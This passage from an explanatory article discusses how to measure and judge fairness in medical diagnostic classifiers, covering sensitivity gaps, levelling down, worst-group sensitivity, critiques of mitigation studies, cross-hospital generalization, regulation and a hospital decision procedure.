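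The method can't show that a gap is unavoidable, because a poor model may get a result of zero by being equally poor for similar patients in every group. In the case-mix example, reweighting removes the whole gap of 10.5 points. But if better training raised sensitivity for early cases from 0.60 to 0.80, sensitivity would reach 0.905 in group A and 0.86 in group B, and the gap would shrink to 4.5 points.

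Controlling for too much can also make the check useless. If the full image reveals which group a patient belongs to, weighting by the full image compares the group only with itself, so the result is zero whatever the model predicts. Controlling for a few recorded variables, such as stage and age, is more informative.

### When a gap is unfair

A gap alone doesn't show that a classifier is unfair. Zhang and colleagues argue that some gaps need no correction, such as those that arise because older patients have several illnesses that make diagnosis harder. Forcing equality in such cases, they argue, could leave everyone worse off. Pfohl and colleagues add that fairness depends on what happens to patients when a hospital acts on the results, not only on the model.

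A charge of unfairness should therefore specify what is wrong. In the case-mix example, group B's patients can complain that the classifier misses 26% of their disease compared with 15.5% of group A's, especially if the developer could have trained it on more early cases and chose not to. They can't complain that it treats them differently from group A's patients at the same stage. If the classifier also detected fewer early cases in group B than in group A, they would have both complaints.

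It also matters why the case mix differs between groups. Group B may have more early cases because its members attend screening regularly. If so, a later screening round may catch some of the missed cases. Group A may have more advanced cases because its members struggle to see a doctor. Its higher sensitivity would then partly result from late diagnosis, and group A could be worse off despite having fewer missed cases.

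## How to compare models and decide whether one is good enough

A hospital could choose the classifier with the smallest TPR gap, the highest worst-group sensitivity or the highest mean sensitivity, and end up with three different models. Suppose four models have the same false positive rate (FPR) and these sensitivities in two groups:

| Model | Group A | Group B | Mean | Worst group | TPR gap |
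|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.785 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.865 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Model 2 has the smallest gap, but model 1 finds a larger share of the cases in each group. Model 3 has the highest worst-group sensitivity, one percentage point above model 1's. If group A has 1,000 positives and group B has 100, switching from model 1 to model 3 would find one more case in group B and miss 90 more in group A. Model 4 has the highest mean but misses 26% of the cases in group B.

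### Fixing the false positive rate first

A classifier that labels every patient positive gets a perfect score on all three measures, and one that flags 30% of patients at random has almost no true-positive-rate gap. Capping the false-positive rate at 0.10 excludes both, and a classifier that flags patients at random then can't reach a sensitivity above about 0.10.

Real models have a milder form of the same problem, since one may have a higher worst-group sensitivity than another only because its threshold is lower. To compare them fairly, an analyst can set both thresholds on validation data so that the models have the same FPR, then compare their sensitivities on the test data. Zhang and colleagues reported sensitivity at a fixed specificity because people often find it easier to name an acceptable FPR than an acceptable threshold.

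The cap on the false-positive rate (FPR) should apply in every group, because the overall rate can be low even when one group's rate is high. For example, if group A has nine times as many healthy patients as group B, FPRs of 0.05 in A and 0.55 in B give an overall FPR of 0.10.

The right cap on the false-positive rate (FPR) depends on how many false alarms an extra detected case is worth. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease and the hospital would accept nine false alarms for each extra case. Among 1,000 patients, raising sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.85 finds five more cases, which justifies up to 45 more false alarms. There are 900 healthy patients, so the hospital could let the FPR rise by up to 5 percentage points.

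### Equality or a higher minimum

The gap measures equality between groups. Worst-group sensitivity reflects the idea, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that we should judge an arrangement by how the worst-off fare under it.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe two arguments for equality. Some philosophers think inequality is bad in itself, so a group has a complaint whenever it fares worse than others through no fault of its own. Others object to inequality because it can stigmatise people and divide communities.

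The main objection to the true-positive-rate gap is that a classifier can close it just by getting worse for the better-served group. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white patients. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.70 for Black patients and 0.90 for white patients. The developer reclassifies some borderline Black patients as high risk, which raises the sensitivity for Black patients to 0.80, but going further would cause too many false alarms. The developer could still close the gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk until the sensitivity for white patients also fell to 0.80. That would miss 100 more cancers for every 1,000 white patients with the disease, without helping any Black patients.

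Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025) make the same point with algebra in *M2FGB*. If four groups have error rates *e*₁ < *e*₂ < *e*₃ < *e*₄, the gap is *e*₄ − *e*₁. Making the classifier slightly worse for the best-served group raises *e*₁ and reduces the gap, but the highest error rate is still *e*₄, so worst-group performance doesn't improve.

Common training methods can cause unintended levelling down. Requiring two groups to have equal sensitivity doesn't determine how high that sensitivity should be, and developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Accuracy falls least when the calls that change are for patients about whom the model is least certain, and both groups include such patients. The way to reach equality with the least loss of accuracy is therefore often to raise one group's sensitivity and lower the other's.

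Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this when they ran slightly modified tutorial code from Fairlearn on census data. Equalising the true positive rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show whether the men's loss was avoidable. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for computer vision made sensitivity more equal by lowering its average in every group.

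Most egalitarians also care about how well people fare, so they can reply that levelling down improves equality but makes the overall outcome worse. Levelling down can also have indirect benefits. When opponents challenged same-sex marriage in court, Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences until the courts had settled the state's marriage law, and supporters of same-sex couples welcomed the decision.

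Mittelstadt and colleagues think such arguments rarely justify missing more cancers, because finding one patient's cancer doesn't stop a classifier from finding another's. But patients can still compete for follow-up tests. If a clinic can do 100 biopsies a week and the classifier flags 150 people, finding more cancers in one group may mean finding fewer in another. Moving some biopsies to the worse-served group would lower sensitivity in the better-served one, but this isn't levelling down, because the worse-served group gains.

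Choosing the model with the highest worst-group sensitivity avoids the problem. Suppose that model's worst-group sensitivity is 0.82. A model with equal sensitivity in every group can't exceed 0.82, because its shared sensitivity is also its worst-group sensitivity. Every group therefore does at least as well under the chosen model as under any model with equal sensitivities. Pereira and colleagues give a general proof, which they credit to Martinez and colleagues. The result applies to true sensitivities, so a hospital using noisy estimates from small groups can still choose the wrong model.

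Maximising the minimum has a cost too, because worst-group sensitivity ignores how well the other groups do. Pereira and colleagues therefore train their models to minimise a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) × average error + λ × error in the worst group

A value of λ = 1 would consider only the worst group, and λ = 0 only the average.

A third approach is to require a minimum sensitivity in every group and tolerate some inequality above it. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a version called "minimum rate constraints". This approach suits diagnosis well because a patient whose cancer is missed is not helped if the classifier misses cancers just as often in other groups. The true-positive-rate gap is still useful as a warning that something may be wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that use and object mainly to choosing models by the gap.

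### What happened to each measure in mitigation studies

Studies of fairness methods often report only that the gap shrank. To know whether patients benefited, a reader also needs each group's sensitivity and false-positive rate before and after the method was applied.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published an early comparison of nine methods for training chest X-ray classifiers. Methods designed to help the worst-off group did no better than training on equal numbers of images from each group. Methods that penalised differences between groups could eliminate the gaps in sensitivity and specificity, but only with penalties so strong that performance fell substantially in every group. With the three methods the researchers examined most closely, any gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity. Their main results concern the "no finding" label.

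Newer methods may do better, but their published results can be hard to interpret. An example is the training penalty from *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, which cut the combined disparity in sensitivity and FPR on retinal scans by about a third. The formula for the disparity is:

1 − ½ × (lowest sensitivity / highest sensitivity + lowest FPR / highest FPR)

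A model with sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.60 in two groups, and FPRs of 0.20 and 0.10, would score 0.42. A model with sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.55 and FPRs of 0.10 and 0.08 would score 0.14, although it misses a larger share of the cases in both groups.

The study gives ratios and changes in AUROC but not the sensitivity of any group. Its two fairness measures imply that the ratio of the lowest group sensitivity to the highest, averaged over age, race and sex, was between 0.75 and 1 without the penalty and between 0.85 and 1 with it. Because these ranges overlap, the published figures don't prove that sensitivity became more equal across groups or that it rose in the worst group.

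Two things still suggest that the method didn't narrow the gap by lowering sensitivity in the better-off groups. The penalty is larger when sick patients in the lowest-scoring group score below healthy patients, and lowering the scores of sick patients in other groups can't reduce it. AUROC also fell only slightly. A table of each group's sensitivity would show whether any group got worse.

In *Test-fairness deep learning with influence score*, Wu, Shih and colleagues (2026) have the opposite problem, because their fairness score understates what changed. They trained a network to tell melanomas from moles in a South Korean collection and in ISIC 2019, which has images from six other countries. They then removed 126 of the network's 512 features. Together, those 126 were good predictors of which collection an image came from. The fairness score compares what they call sensitivity, but their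 formula divides correct calls by all images, which gives accuracy. The gap in accuracy fell from 0.064 to 0.053.

The study's test counts imply that the column labelled "specificity" is actually the share of melanomas detected, so the results for melanoma are:

| | South Korea, before | South Korea, after | ISIC, before | ISIC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
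| FPR | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Worst-group sensitivity rose by 7 points, and the gap fell from 7 points to 3. Sensitivity improved in both groups, as one would want. But the FPR also rose in both groups, and lowering the original network's threshold would have raised both sensitivity and the FPR. Wu and colleagues would need to compare the two networks at the same FPR to show that removing the features helped.

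### An improvement smaller than its variation between splits

*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 768 women of Pima heritage to compare an ordinary logistic regression with a neural network trained to predict diabetes while hiding the patient's age group from a second network. The table shows the results on the main test set of 154 women.

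| | Logistic regression | Debiased network |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 10 of 16 (0.63) | 9 of 16 (0.56) |
| 30 to 50 | 19 of 29 (0.66) | 19 of 29 (0.66) |
| Over 50 | 5 of 9 (0.56) | 7 of 9 (0.78) |
| Mean group sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Worst-group sensitivity | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| TPR gap | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The mean improved by 5 points, worst-group sensitivity barely changed, and the gap more than doubled. But the two models' true-positive counts differ by only two cases in the oldest group and one in the youngest. If the true sensitivity were 0.63 in all three groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.21. The results therefore give no good reason to think that either model's sensitivity differs by age group.

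The researchers then divided the 768 women into training and test sets in five other ways and repeated the experiment. The average gap was 0.328 for logistic regression and 0.303 for the debiased network, a difference of 0.025. But the gap's standard deviation across splits was more than 0.27 for both models. The network had the smaller gap in three splits, the larger gap in one, and the same gap in the fifth. If debiasing had no effect, the network would still have the smaller gap in at least three of the four untied splits about 31% of the time.

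The worst-off group changed too. Under logistic regression, women over 50 had the lowest sensitivity in the main test set. Averaged over the five splits, they had the highest, at 0.74, compared with 0.45 for women under 30. A developer who relied on the main test set could have tried to help the wrong group. The oldest group had 9 to 13 positives in each test set, so one patient could change its sensitivity by 8 to 11 percentage points.

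Yata and colleagues rightly conclude that the improvement is indistinguishable from sampling variation. They also acknowledge that they used the test set to choose the debiasing strength, which makes the network's results look better than they should. Because the two models have different designs, even a clear difference between them might not have been due to the debiasing.

### Whether a small gap carries over to another hospital

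A hospital usually buys a model that somebody else has tested. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model with a small gap where it was trained also has a small gap elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, using six training methods and many settings, and tested them on five other chest X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

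Models with a high AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere, but their gaps elsewhere were much less predictable. Of the 16 pairs of a label and a patient attribute studied, such as fluid around the lungs and age, there were five in which models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation ranged from 0.98 for fluid and age to −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

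A gap can appear when a model is tested on a different dataset. On CheXpert, one model trained on that dataset wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, that error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also tested rules for choosing a model when a developer has data from only one source. Among models with a satisfactory AUROC, the one with the smallest gap on the developer's own data was not generally the best choice. Models whose internal features encoded the least information about patients' age, sex or race had smaller gaps, on average, on data from other sources. The reported *p* value is below 10⁻⁹⁰, but it appears to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages for each rule, and more resampling can make such a *p* value as small as one likes. Only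 one of the five outside datasets records race, so the evidence on race is also more limited than the number of models suggests.

Even on the original data, models with smaller gaps in error rates for "no finding" had larger differences between groups in how closely their predicted probabilities matched actual rates. This drawback matters to a hospital that shows doctors the probability and not just a positive or negative result.

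These findings strongly support testing a model on local patients before using it. A small gap in the developer's data is weak evidence that the gap will be small at another hospital, even if the developer measured it well.

### What the rules require

Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, summarises the legal position as of October 2026:

- **European Union.** The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are binding, but lawmakers have postponed them. They apply from December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.
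- **United States, device regulation.** The Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 guidance on managing AI-enabled devices is still a draft and isn't binding. Its final guidance of August 2025 covers planned changes to software that is already authorised.
- **United States, civil rights.** A federal regulation forbids discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. The organisations it covers must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk.

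As Alluhaibi describes them, none of these rules sets a maximum gap or a minimum sensitivity for each group. Alluhaibi proposes that institutions choose a clinically justified tolerance for the gap before they see the results, and uses 0.05 as a hypothetical example. In a study by Jackson, Yan and Malin, training on extra copies of under-represented cases reduced a difference in the rate of missed cases between race groups from about 0.084 to 0.021, which would be within that tolerance. But a model can also meet a tolerance by missing more cases in the group it served better, so a hospital can't rely on the tolerance alone.

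Reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI, which covers studies of prediction models, specify what a paper should disclose, not how well a model must perform. Alluhaibi drew on TRIPOD+AI and three other guidelines to make a ten-item checklist and applied it to 87 publications. Of these, 83% reported group sizes, but only 44% reported the uncertainty of the groups' results, 36% reported the threshold and how it was chosen, and 8% described a plan for monitoring fairness after deployment. A hospital will therefore often have to ask the developer for the counts it needs.

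### A decision procedure

The hospital should write down its rules before anyone sees the results:

1. **Groups.** List the groups and combinations of groups to test, and say what will happen to patients with no recorded group.
2. **Threshold.** Fix the decision threshold, or the rule for choosing it, using separate data. If different groups are to have different thresholds, get legal and clinical approval first.
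3. **Floor.** Choose the lowest acceptable sensitivity. Current care is a useful guide, since a floor below what doctors already achieve could make patients worse off, and one far above it could exclude a model that would help.
4. **FPR cap.** Choose the highest acceptable FPR in any group, using the relative harm of a missed case and a false alarm.
5. **Tolerated gap.** Choose the largest difference in sensitivity that would be acceptable without further investigation.
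6. **Sample.** Work out how many positives each group needs, and collect them from patients like those on whom the hospital will use the model.

There are three possible results for each rule. With a floor of 0.80, an FPR cap of 0.15 and a tolerated gap of 0.10, they are:

| Rule | Pass | Fail | Not enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Sensitivity is clearly above 0.80 in every group | It is clearly below 0.80 in some group | Neither |
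| FPR cap | FPR is clearly below 0.15 in every group | It is clearly above 0.15 in some group | Neither |
| Tolerated gap | Every difference is clearly within 0.10 | Some difference is clearly larger | Neither |

"Clearly" means that the confidence interval lies entirely on one side of the limit, or that an equivalent test, such as the floor test, gives that result. For a group with 100 positives, the model passes the floor test if it detects 87 or more, fails the reverse test if it detects 72 or fewer, and has an inconclusive result in between. Unlike the test for passing, the test for failure needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

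The model fails if it fails any rule, and passes only if it passes all three. Otherwise the result is inconclusive because there is not enough data, and the hospital can collect more positive cases from the uncertain groups or run the model without showing doctors its results. It shouldn't treat an inconclusive result as a pass just because the group is small.

A model that fails only the gap limit calls for some judgment. Suppose a model has sensitivities of 0.97 and 0.85, and doctors working without it achieve 0.80 in both groups. Rejecting the model would be levelling down, because sensitivity would be lower for both groups. The hospital should look for the cause of the gap and press the developer to raise the lower sensitivity, but it could reasonably use the model in the meantime if it records its reasons. The sensitivity floor and the FPR cap should not have such exceptions.

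If several models pass, the hospital can set them to the same FPR and choose the one with the highest worst-group sensitivity. If two are too close to separate, the one that finds more cases overall is the better choice. A model chosen from many probably scored well partly by chance, so the hospital needs to check its sensitivities on new patients.

In the three-group hospital example, the classifier detected 630 of 700, 168 of 200 and 60 of 100 cases in groups A, B and C at an FPR of 0.10. It fails two of the three rules because group C's sensitivity is clearly below the floor and the difference in sensitivity between groups A and C is clearly above 0.10. It passes the FPR cap if the groups have 6,300, 1,800 and 900 healthy patients.

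Now suppose the developer retrains it, and the hospital tests the new version on a fresh sample of the same size:

| Group | Detected | Sensitivity | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 620 of 700 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| B | 174 of 200 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| C | 88 of 100 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Every group now meets the floor, and the upper limit of the FPR interval is about 0.14 even in group C. The 95% interval for each difference in sensitivity lies within ±10 points, so the new version passes all three rules. It found 28 more cases in group C, 6 more in group B and 10 fewer in group A. Before accepting it, the hospital should ask the developer whether group A's apparent loss was necessary for the other groups' gains.
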